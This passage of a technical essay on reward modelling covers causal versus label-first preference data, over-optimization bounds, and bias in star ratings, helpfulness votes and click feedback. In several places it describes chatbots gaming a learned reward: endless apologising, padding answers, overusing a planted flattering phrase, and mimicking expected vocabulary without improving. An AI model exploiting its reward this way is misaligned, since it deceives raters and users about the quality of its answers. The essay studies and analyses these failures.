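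Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the network can predict each label from the others. It also rules out contradictions, such as labels saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. On comparisons of chatbot answers, a model trained on these labels agreed with the majority verdict of four people more often than a model trained on individual human labels did.

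The method failed when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference. They had a language model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. The algorithm was given only the instruction to find the better poem, and it did no better than chance. It can find only a standard that the network already associates with the word "better".

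These poems were in effect label-first, since the prompts ensured that one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. Unlabeled pairs could therefore have shown that the sun mattered, but not whether readers liked or hated it. The algorithm's failure on these poems suggests that its success elsewhere came from the network's knowledge rather than from patterns in the pairs.

Other work points to the network as the main source. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a reward model for images and captions that keeps a pretrained network frozen and, in its 2-billion-parameter version, trains only 2,048 weights on top of it. Each training pair sets an item against a damaged copy of it, so the pairs are label-first. Accuracy levelled off whatever the researchers changed in the training, while the choice of damage determined which qualities the model rewarded.

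### Pretraining as unlabeled data

Pretraining is by far the largest use of unlabeled text in reward modelling, and nobody disputes that it helps. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of additional pretraining. They first trained the network, without labels, to write two different answers to each prompt, and then trained it on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries.

| Unlabeled pairs in the extra pretraining | Accuracy on summaries |
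|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs with some summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Pairs without summaries provided 10.9 of the 18.2 points in the largest gain, or 60%. The model can't have learned how raters judge summaries from these pairs, so most of the benefit must have come from a more general ability to represent and compare answers. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same group, combines self-training on 1.5 million unlabeled examples with written explanations for each verdict. It scored 6.5 points higher in one test than a model trained on the same labels, but the explanations may account for much of that.

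The benefit of pretraining doesn't by itself refute the independence of mechanisms, partly because ordinary text is full of judgments. People write reviews, correct each other, complain about rude replies and thank strangers for good advice. Like the thank-you messages in the earlier example, these reactions are effects of people's judgments, so they can help under the theory. A network pretrained on millions of such exchanges has already been trained on something close to labels.

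The other reason is that better features reduce the number of labels a developer needs. In the causal setting, the error scales as k/m, where k is the number of unknown parameters and m is the number of labeled examples. If a rule based on individual words needs 10,000 weights and a rule based on a network's features needs 100, the second reaches the same error with 1% of the labels. Pretraining lowers k, but somebody still has to provide the labels that set the remaining weights.

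One weak point in this defence is that there is no general reason for the features that help a network predict text to be the ones that raters care about. The two sets of features probably overlap because people write for readers much like the raters and try to be clear, polite and correct. If so, the distribution of human text carries information about human judgment, and independence is false for this kind of data.

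Whichever account is right, the theory is much less useful as a practical guide. A developer who hears that unlabeled answers are useless in causal learning might skip a method that would have saved three quarters of the labels. If the theory makes exceptions for pretraining, better features, noisy labels and simple models, it rules out very little that a developer would want to try. It still predicts that developers will have to pay for labels when a network couldn't have learned the preferences from its pretraining text, such as a company's own rules on tone or the taste of one unusual user. The poems are slight evidence for this, and the modest gains in *PerSPL* are consistent with it.

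### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies compares judged pairs with label-first pairs. A direct test would use the same prompts, starting network and self-training method for both, with perhaps 1,000 labeled pairs and 100,000 unlabeled ones. A language model would write the label-first pairs under contrasting instructions, as in *RLCD*. The same model would write the judged pairs under one neutral instruction, and a judge would pick the better answer in each pair. If direction matters, self-training should help more with the label-first pairs.

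One kind of pair may be easier than the other, in which case the raw gains from self-training wouldn't be comparable. Researchers could flip some of the labels in the easier set until a model trained on all the labels reached the same accuracy on both. They could then report the gain from self-training as a share of the gain from adding all the remaining labels. They should also test every model on separate human comparisons. Otherwise, a model could appear to improve on label-first pairs just by getting better at recognising the instructions' effects on style.

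A third set would help to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the texts. A judge would relabel the label-first pairs, as in *RLCD*'s own comparison, so the clusters would stay the same but the labels would come from reading the text. If self-training helped just as much on this set, the clusters would matter more than whether the text or the label came first.

Pretraining would still confound the result if the judge had ordinary tastes, because the network could guess them. A stricter version would use an arbitrary rule, such as preferring answers that mention a colour. In the label-first set, the instructions would require a colour in one answer of each pair. In the judged set, the answers would be written without that instruction, and a program would pick the one that mentions a colour, choosing at random if both or neither did. The theory predicts that, once the model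 has a few labels, unlabeled pairs will help it find the rule in the first set but not in the second. Wen and colleagues' poems would be an easy place to start, since they already supply the first set and need only a few labels showing which poem wins.

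## Training a chatbot against the reward model

Training a chatbot against a reward model makes high-scoring answers more common, so the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like the ones raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, calls this "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". Unlike a change of users or topics, this shift follows the reward model's own mistakes, because training makes answers with mistakenly high scores more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The chatbot learned to keep apologising, and the training collapsed. Researchers call it over-optimization when scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

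### The same rule on unfamiliar answers

When raters judge finished answers, over-optimization can happen without any change in their standards. Suppose their reward for an answer is its quality minus one point for every hundred words beyond 300. In the training data, 100-word answers have a quality of 1, 200-word answers 2 and 300-word answers 3. A reward model fits this data perfectly whether it scores quality, length in hundreds of words, or the average of the two.

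Suppose training happens to produce the average. The chatbot can't write anything better than quality 3, but it can add padding.

| Answer | Quality | Learned score | Raters' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 words | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 450 words, padded | 3 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 600 words, padded | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

The reward model gives the 600-word answer an 82% chance of beating the 300-word one, but raters would choose it only 5% of the time. This is the failure under covariate shift that Schölkopf and colleagues warned about. Adding a few comparisons with padded answers would help, but adding more of the original kind wouldn't, because those contain no padded answers.

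A short calculation shows when the decline starts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard formula for the best chatbot that a developer can get from a learned score r while penalising drift from the starting chatbot π₀:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)).

Here β measures how hard the developer optimises. If R is the raters' true reward, differentiating its average with respect to β gives

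change in average R per unit of β = Cov(R, r),

where the covariance is over the answers that the chatbot currently writes. True reward therefore rises as long as higher-scoring answers are really better among those answers. In the example, the covariance is positive while the answers still differ in quality. It turns negative once nearly all of them have quality 3 and differ only in padding.

An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always lead to a decline in the true reward. Sometimes the true reward stays flat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point and argues that the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimization favours. In one case the paper cites, a prompt change raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the explanations imitated the expected vocabulary, but the model became no better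 at identifying defects.

### When the label came first

Label-first data has a further problem. The best-fitting reward for such data, s(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), compares how likely the winners' process and the losers' process are to produce a text. The reward model is therefore trained to tell which process a text came from, but the chatbot's new answers came from neither. Nobody fixed a label before the chatbot wrote them, so there is no correct label to predict. Schölkopf and colleagues' procedure for new inputs in anticausal learning begins by finding out whether P(Y) or P(X|Y) has changed, but the new texts have no Y.

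Putting s into the formula for the best chatbot shows what can go wrong. If the chatbot starts out writing like the losers' process, then

π(y) ∝ p₋(y) · (p₊(y)/p₋(y))^β.

At β = 1, the chatbot writes exactly like the winners' process, and stronger optimization pushes it beyond that process. The table shows this for the earlier example of safe answers and bulleted lists, where β = 0 corresponds to the harmful instruction and β = 1 to the harmless one.

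| β | Safe answers | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 99.6% |

As β rises above 2, safety hardly improves, but lists keep becoming more common. More data would move the reward model's bonus for lists towards zero if raters who don't care about lists had judged the answers, but with label-first data it only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise.

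This argument is an inference from the theory, and the evidence on it is mixed. Wang and colleagues' flattery experiment supports it: after training against an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the planted phrase in nearly all its answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* measured accuracy when a planted phrase stops predicting which answer is preferred. The researchers planted a stock opening phrase mostly in the chosen training answers, then put it in 30% of both chosen and rejected test answers. An ordinary reward model's average accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue was 59.2%, compared with 70.6% for one trained without the phrase. Both experiments show the danger of one planted cue, but they don't show that label-first data as a whole is dangerous.

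*RLCD*'s results count against the argument. With the smaller LLaMA model, label-first pairs produced much better chatbots than judged labels on the same texts, so optimising a label-first reward doesn't always produce a bad chatbot. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) also suggests that reward models can learn more from such pairs than the marks of the recipe that produced them. The researchers trained reward models to favour harmful advice, using 1,000 pairs of harmful and sound answers that a model wrote on request in eight areas such as medicine and law. The reward models also favoured harmful answers on general open-ended questions. However, the researchers built the test pairs too, so the result doesn't show how these reward models would score answers from a chatbot trained to get high scores.

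Some label-first recipes seem especially likely to become less useful during training. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) makes losing answers by cutting a good answer short, shuffling it or swapping in an answer to another prompt, then uses the reward model for reinforcement learning. A chatbot that already writes well rarely makes these mistakes, so the reward model has to rank its answers by differences that were not in the reward model's training data.

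### Accuracy on new prompts and new answers

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls generalization to unseen prompts, answers and chatbots the central obstacle in reward modelling. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, in which the questions change, from response shift, in which the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different source. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts causes response shift.

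In an early experiment, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model for English summaries by translating the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German (*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*). Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
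|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | Original | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Original | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

New answers reduced the reward model's accuracy more than new prompts did. One likely reason is that both answers in a pair share the prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't change their order. The model may also have relied little on the prompt, since its accuracy dropped less than expected even when the prompts were random words.

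LeVine and colleagues also changed words in the answers at random. With moderate changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. Its confidence dropped to match only when the text was close to nonsense. Moderate changes are probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, because a chatbot drifts gradually away from familiar answers. But translations and random edits aren't chosen to get high scores, so these tests may understate the damage that optimization does.

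Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model can do more harm when a chatbot trains on them. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that they often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so it used only prompts from the reward model's training data. It also excluded maths prompts, because including them had lowered the chatbot's result on a maths competition benchmark by 2%. Larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled the chatbot's unfamiliar answers better.

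A reward model can also separate existing answers clearly and still be unreliable during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) scored existing answer pairs from several data sets. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers was largest for HelpSteer3, but the reward model had trouble consistently scoring new answers to HelpSteer3's complex instructions. *Rufus-Air* instead trained on prompts from HH-RLHF and subtracted a length penalty from the learned score.

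### Over-optimization curves

Asking people to judge answers at every step of training would be too expensive, so most experiments use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. A smaller reward model learns from the gold model's labels, the chatbot trains against the smaller model, and the gold model measures the true result. Gao and colleagues published the classic finding in 2023, and Aouad and colleagues summarise it. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained chatbot and the original one, which measures how far its answers have moved. As K grows, the gold reward first rises roughly in proportion to √K, then declines.

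Aouad and colleagues add the number of comparisons, M, and prove that in a simplified model

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first term limits what any drift of size K can achieve. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further drift can't bring more real improvement, but it does increase the risk of over-optimization.

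To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test hardly distinguishes it from √(log M). Returns diminish quickly under either curve. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

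The proof assumes that the original chatbot is "reward-blind" and that whoever selects the pairs to compare knows nothing about their rewards. These assumptions resemble the independence of mechanisms. Label-first pairs break the second assumption because one answer was meant to be better from the start. The bound therefore applies only to judged data.

A reward model's high accuracy on old answers doesn't guarantee good results from training a chatbot against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges that write their verdicts as text. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from pairs of human-written stories, with labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were more accurate at every size than those that gave only the verdict. Each judge then trained a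 chatbot by repeatedly picking the better of two new stories. The gold model compared different versions of the chatbot, and each version received an Elo rating based on its wins, as in chess.

Chatbots trained by verdict-only judges peaked higher than those trained by reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons. They also lost fewer points after the peak, an average of 60 by the end of training compared with 130. Further training could make a judge more accurate but its chatbot worse. One reasoning judge produced a better chatbot at 79.2% accuracy than it did after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. In another run, a trained reasoning judge's chatbot peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501. The same judge model with no training on stories was only about 60% accurate, but its chatbot finished at 542.

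Larger chatbots also started to decline earlier. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one with 4 billion around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the 460 steps. More capable chatbots may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues didn't test this.

The gold model is also a weak point, because it was trained on human stories but scored stories that were increasingly unlike them. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the verdict-only judge's chatbot wrote at its peak began with the same line. A different model compared stories from the two groups of chatbots and chose the verdict-only group in 42 of 80 cases, which is not clearly different from chance. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse.

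### Correcting the reward model during training

If the raters' rule stays the same, a developer can use the usual remedy for covariate shift and give more weight to old pairs that the current chatbot would be likely to write. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the weight for a pair in which a beat b as

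π_new(a) π_new(b) P(a beats b) / [π_old(a) π_old(b) P(a beats b)] = π_new(a) π_new(b) / [π_old(a) π_old(b)].

The raters' rule is the same before and after the shift, so it cancels from the fraction. This cancellation fails for label-first pairs, whose original probability is p₊(a)p₋(b). The new chatbot writes both answers in the same way, so there is no new winner distribution to put in the numerator.

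If the network is too simple to represent the raters' rule exactly, the weights matter even with unlimited data, as with the crude model for code and poems. But weighting would not help in the padding example, because every long answer in the training data was also good.

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model with these weights once or twice during reinforcement learning. They then measured how often a gold model rated the trained model's answers above reference answers. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, two rounds of retraining raised this share by 9 to 28 percentage points on summaries and by about 3 points on chat.

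Much of this gain may not come from the weights. The method also changes the penalty for drift to measure distance from the most recent version of the chatbot instead of the original. In one test, ordinary training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so the penalty accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, because extreme weights make estimates noisy. A pair that has become e^100 times less likely then keeps a weight of about 0.9, so the new reward model learns from almost the same data as the old one.

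Another option is to retrain the reward model on the chatbot's new answers without asking raters to judge them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows a problem with one such method, which treats the highest-scoring answer in a group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. For one question, these were "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both are correct, and their scores differed by only 0.25, so training on this pair teaches the reward model to favor one wording over another. The paper's own method instead compares each score with a reference value and counts both answers as good.

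### Searching for causal features

Three recent methods use different causal graphs, but all try to make the reward depend only on features that should affect the verdict. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits a network's representation of the text into a useful part and an irrelevant part. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks how well an answer reflects the intent behind the prompt. Ng and colleagues try to recover the hidden factors that produced the text.

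| Method | Assumed graph |
|---|---|
| Splitting the representation | prompt and answer → useful and irrelevant features → reward |
| Reconstructing the intent | prompt → intent → answer ← style; intent → reward |
| Recovering hidden factors | useful and spurious factors → text; cue → spurious factors; useful factors → reward |

In the first graph, the text comes before its features and the reward, as in ordinary judged data. In the other two, the text is an effect of something hidden, so part of the method works from effect to cause.

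Whether stable features make predictions robust also depends on the causal graph, according to *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022). In anticausal learning, even perfectly stable features don't guarantee the best predictions on new data, because the proportions of the labels can change (label shift). Randomizing the order of the answers in each pair avoids this particular problem by keeping the two labels equally likely.

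One method splits the representation into a useful part and an irrelevant part, and calculates the reward from the useful part alone. A second predictor predicts the verdict from the irrelevant part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. The network must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together. The table shows the results on maths, where "new" means benchmarks outside the training distribution. The bottleneck method limits how much information the representation can keep, and the contrastive method trains the representation to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

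| Reward model | Its accuracy: familiar | New | Chatbot's accuracy: familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| Bottleneck | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Contrastive | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| Split representation | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The bottleneck model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on existing answers, but reinforcement learning against it ruined the chatbot. The split representation did best, slightly ahead of the contrastive method. The planted phrase lowered the split representation's average accuracy on familiar dialogue by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model.

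It isn't clear why the method works. Its training objective doesn't specify which features are causal. It removes from the irrelevant part anything that predicts the verdict. In the training data, the planted phrase predicts the verdict 80% of the time, so it should end up in the useful part. The method also limits how much information the useful part can hold, which may help, but the bottleneck model had a similar limit and lost 4.0 points in the same test.

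**Reconstructing the intent.** Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct, from an answer, a language model's representation of the prompt. Each of the 20,000 prompts has four answers from different sources, so that quirks of style average out, leaving what the answers share. A large reconstruction error suggests that an answer has missed the prompt's intent. The reward model's training loss includes the difference in error between the two answers being compared, which in effect lowers the reward of answers with larger errors.

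The decoder needs no preference labels. Its error was smaller for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but smaller for the chosen answer than for the rejected one in only 48.7%. This fits the theory of causal learning well. Unlabeled answers are effects of the prompt, so a model can learn from them what a relevant answer looks like, but not which of two relevant answers raters prefer.

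The method raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy rose on reasoning and difficult chat questions but fell on safety, from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, which the decoder can wrongly treat as irrelevant. The researchers reduced this problem by switching off the correction for the most extreme 7% of training pairs. They also warn that the method may reward false answers that are on topic.

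When the new reward model chose the best of eight answers, the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%. Lu and colleagues did not report results from reinforcement learning, which would be a harder test. A chatbot could probably lower the reconstruction error just by repeating the question.

Ng and colleagues prove that the useful hidden factors can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the spurious cue is known and changes the spurious factors enough. Their method trains a network to encode text as two sets of hidden variables and then decode it, with a penalty that keeps the first set independent of the cue. The reward model uses only the first set.

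In the earlier tests with planted cues, its lowest accuracy was 63% for flattery and 60% for topics, well above both an ordinary reward model and the invariance penalty. But a reward model that used both sets of hidden variables reached 55% on topics, compared with 31% for the ordinary one, so most of the accuracy gain on topics came from the new encoding, not from separating the factors. Separating them did reduce the measured bias from 0.42 to 0.15. These tests used small models and no reinforcement learning.

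The definition of a useful factor is also strict, because the factor must be independent of the cue. In the padding example, better answers in the training data are always longer, so quality is not independent of length. With length as the cue, the method would discard quality too.

A second version of the theorem uses several raters instead of requiring a known cue. It assumes that no spurious factor influences every rater, and keeps only the factors that all of them respond to. If every rater gives longer answers higher marks, the method will treat length as something people really value.

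## Star ratings, helpfulness votes and clicks

Developers choose the texts that paid raters see, so they know the text came before the judgment. Far more judgments come from unpaid people who rate a restaurant, mark a review as helpful or copy a chatbot's answer. These records are cheap, but their causal direction depends on who wrote the text, who judged it and in what order.

| Judgment | Writer of the text | Judge | Order |
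|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | Reviewer | The same reviewer | Either |
| Helpfulness vote | Reviewer | Other readers | Text, then vote |
| Click, copy or upvote on a chatbot's answer | Chatbot, replying to a user | That user | Text, then reaction |

### Star ratings and the peak-end test

Jin and colleagues treat a reviewer's sentiment as the cause of the review, and Veitch and colleagues assume that reviewers write the text to explain the score. A diner who had enjoyed a meal more would have written a different review, but editing a finished review doesn't change what the diner thought of the meal.

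Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* that a review's text can come before its rating or after it. Some reviewers list the good and bad points and think them over to reach a rating, while others react at once and then write a justification. To tell the two apart, they use the peak-end rule from psychology, according to which people's quick judgments of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. A rating that came first should therefore be close to the average sentiment of the review's strongest and last sentences, while one that came after the text should be close to the average sentiment of all the sentences.

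Let y be the number of stars and s₁ to sₙ the sentiment of the n sentences, also from 1 to 5. The peak is the score furthest from the neutral value of 3. The two distances are

λ₁ = |y − (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n|

λ₂ = |y − (s_peak + sₙ)/2|.

The test classes a review as text-first if λ₁ is smaller and as rating-first if λ₂ is smaller.

One of the paper's examples is a four-star review of a casino bar. The reviewer praises the place and its grilled cheese in four sentences, which score 4.57, 4.67, 4.53 and 4.20. In the last sentence, which scores 1.60, the reviewer advises asking for two dipping sauces because one isn't enough. The average score is 3.91, so λ₁ is about 0.09. The average of the peak (4.67) and the end (1.60) is 3.14, so λ₂ is about 0.87, and the test classes the review as text-first.

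Lyu and colleagues applied the test to reviews with at least five sentences.

| Source | Reviews | Text-first | Rating-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 34,851 | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 2,582 | 54% | 46% |
| App reviews | 9,696 | 39% | 61% |

### Causation or a pattern of averaging?

The casino review shows that the test's result can depend on the score of a single sentence. The sentence about the sauces is a compliment, but the program scored it as a complaint. If the sentence had received a neutral score of 3, λ₁ would be 0.19 and λ₂ would be 0.17, and the review would count as rating-first.

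Another problem is that the scores reflect a classifier's confidence that a sentence is positive or negative, not the intensity of the sentiment. The "peak" is therefore the sentence with the clearest sentiment, which may be a mild remark such as "The food was good."

The method assigns every review to one of two groups, even when neither formula fits well. In the app reviews classed as text-first, the average of the sentence scores still missed the rating by about one star. Two formulas unrelated to causal direction could also split the reviews roughly in half. Lyu and colleagues report that λ₁ and λ₂ differ significantly between the two groups, but they formed the groups by comparing λ₁ with λ₂, so this difference doesn't validate the split.

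Even with perfect scores, a pattern of averaging wouldn't show whether the rating or the text came first. A diner may settle on three stars after weighing up the whole evening, then describe each course in turn. The test would probably class that review as text-first, although the rating came first. Another diner may write a long, balanced account and then base the rating on a rude waiter. The peak-end rule also describes how people remember an experience, and the sentences of a review may not follow the order of events.

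The test's results also fit poorly with how the websites collect reviews. *Front-Loaded or Balanced?* (2025) compares reviews from Yelp, where users rate before they write, with reviews from the film site Letterboxd, where they write first. Yet the test classes most of the Yelp reviews as text-first. The order of the form doesn't prove which came first, since users may compose a review in their heads before rating or go back to change the stars, but it is more direct evidence than an average.

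Experiments can set whether participants rate or review first. *Review First or Rate First* (Qahri-Saremi, Kordzadeh and Turel, 2026) describes four randomized experiments on this order, with 1,101 participants, and reports that a small change in the reviewing process can improve the quality of reviews. Such data would allow a proper check of the peak-end test, since researchers would know which participants rated first.

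The disagreement may be partly about what the label is. Jin and colleagues mean the reviewer's underlying sentiment, which normally exists before the review, whereas Lyu and colleagues predict the recorded stars, which a reviewer can choose afterwards. Both accounts can be true of one review. For example, a bad meal might annoy a diner, whose annoyance shapes the text, and writing the review might then lead the diner to give one star instead of two.

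Whether a reviewer writes the text or chooses the stars first may matter less for the theory's predictions than the fact that the same person does both. The meal is a common cause of the text and the stars, so unlabeled reviews can carry information about the ratings in either order. This is an inference, and Lyu and colleagues didn't test semi-supervised learning.

### Prompts that describe the direction

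Lyu and colleagues tested whether language models predict star ratings better when the prompt describes the right order of review and rating. One prompt presents a customer who wrote the review and then chose a rating, and the other a customer who chose a rating and then explained it. The table gives F1 scores (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 100) on Yelp reviews.

| Model | Text-first reviews: text-first prompt | Rating-first prompt | Rating-first reviews: text-first prompt | Rating-first prompt |
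|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6.1 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 55.2 | 36.2 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 52.7 | 35.1 | 54.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3 | 38.4 | 54.4 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6 | 52.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 72.5 | 76.8 |

On rating-first reviews, the matching prompt was better for five models and made no difference for GPT-3.5. On text-first reviews, it was better for only three of the six.

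The largest improvement over a neutral prompt was 32.1 points, for GPT-2 on rating-first reviews. But a prompt with the wrong order often helped too. On the same reviews, GPT-4 scored 62.6 with the neutral prompt, 72.5 with the wrong order and 76.8 with the right one. The wrong order thus produced about 70% of the improvement that the right order did, perhaps because both prompts include an instruction to take the customer's point of view. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-3 did better with the wrong order on both kinds of review.

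Lyu and colleagues take the success of the matching prompts as a sign that their causal split is plausible, but these mixed results give the split little support. Language models also scored higher on rating-first reviews with the neutral prompt, perhaps only because these reviews are easier. For example, the rating-first review shown in the paper ends with the customer complaining about having to give even one star.

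### Helpfulness votes

The direction is much clearer for helpfulness votes. One person writes a review, and other people read it and decide whether it helped them. A model that predicts votes from reviews therefore learns in the causal direction, like a reward model trained on paid raters' judgments.

Product type can still be a confounder. Veitch and colleagues suggest that book reviews may be more positive than others and that people who buy books may also be more willing to mark reviews as helpful. Suppose 80% of book reviews and 40% of clothing reviews are positive, and readers mark 30% of book reviews and 10% of clothing reviews as helpful, regardless of the review's tone. With equal numbers of book and clothing reviews, 23% of positive reviews and 15% of negative ones are marked helpful, so praise seems to make readers more likely to mark a review as helpful even though it has no effect.

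This confounder is easier to control for than a chatbot user's expertise, because a shop knows what product each review is about. The developer can compare book reviews only with other book reviews, which removes the false advantage of praise.

Sentiment may also affect votes. Veitch and colleagues note that an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which readers find useful. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How the structure of online reviews shapes their helpfulness* describes research in which the way praise and criticism develop over a review influenced how readers interpreted it.

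The number of votes also depends on how many people saw the review. If 1,000 people read one review and 5% vote for it, it gets 50 votes. If 100 people read a better one and 20% vote for it, it gets 20. A website that puts the reviews with the most votes at the top will widen this gap. Dividing votes by views would correct for how many people saw each review, but not for who chose to read it.

### Learning from clicks, copies and upvotes

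A chatbot's users also react to a finished answer, so the answer causes the judgment. The user usually wrote the prompt too, so the same confounding can occur as in comparisons by users. Most users leave no reaction, and those who do may not be typical.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, propose training reward models on observational feedback, meaning the clicks, copies and upvotes people leave in ordinary use. They name two problems. Feedback contains errors, so it doesn't always match what the user thought. Users also react more often to answers they feel strongly about, so the answers with feedback differ from those the reward model will have to score.

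*CausalRM* handles the errors by changing the training loss to account for how they arise. This can work for the same reason that the share of harmful messages can be estimated from a filter's flag rate. If 10% of pleased voters and 5% of displeased voters press the wrong button, an answer with 56% upvotes pleased 60% of its voters.

To correct for selection, the method uses propensity scores, the probability that a user gives feedback on a given answer. It uses these probabilities to weight the training examples so that answers that rarely get feedback aren't underrepresented. The paper reports that chatbots trained with its reward models improved on two safety tests, by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench.

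### When pleased users vote more often

Suppose 100 people read an entertaining answer and another 100 read a dry one. The entertaining answer pleases 60 of its readers, and 30% of those 60 vote, compared with only 10% of the displeased readers. The dry answer pleases 70 of its readers, and 20% of both the pleased and the displeased readers vote.

| Answer | Pleased readers | Upvotes | Downvotes | Approval among voters |
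|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertaining | 60% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Dry | 70% | 14 | 6 | 70% |

A reward model trained on the votes would prefer the entertaining answer, although the dry one pleases more people. If q is the share of pleased readers, e₁ the chance that a pleased reader votes and e₀ the chance that a displeased one does, then

odds of approval among voters = q/(1 − q) × e₁/e₀.

On the log-odds scale that reward models use, the bias is log(e₁/e₀), which is log 3 ≈ 1.1 for the entertaining answer and zero for the dry one. The ranking goes wrong because the ratio differs between answers. If it were 3 for every answer, all the rewards would rise equally and their order would stay correct.

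Weighting corrects this only if the developer uses separate voting probabilities for pleased and displeased readers. For the entertaining answer, dividing the 18 upvotes by 0.3, the probability that a pleased reader votes, and the 4 downvotes by 0.1, the probability that a displeased reader votes, gives the correct counts of 60 and 40. Dividing both by 0.22, the overall voting rate, raises the total from 22 to 100 but leaves approval at 82%. A propensity score that depends only on the answer's text can't make the correction, because it is the same for pleased and displeased readers.

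The developer can't work out the two separate rates from the votes alone. If 18 of 100 readers upvote, 4 downvote and 78 don't vote, the share who were pleased could be anywhere from 18% to 96%, depending on what the non-voters thought. The developer also needs outside information about who votes.

Displeased users may also vote more often than pleased ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a chatbot system with 34% approval among voters and an estimated 83% among all users. If the whole gap came from different voting rates, displeased users would have voted about 9.5 times as often as pleased ones. A developer who assumed that pleased users vote more would correct the 34% downward and make the estimate worse.

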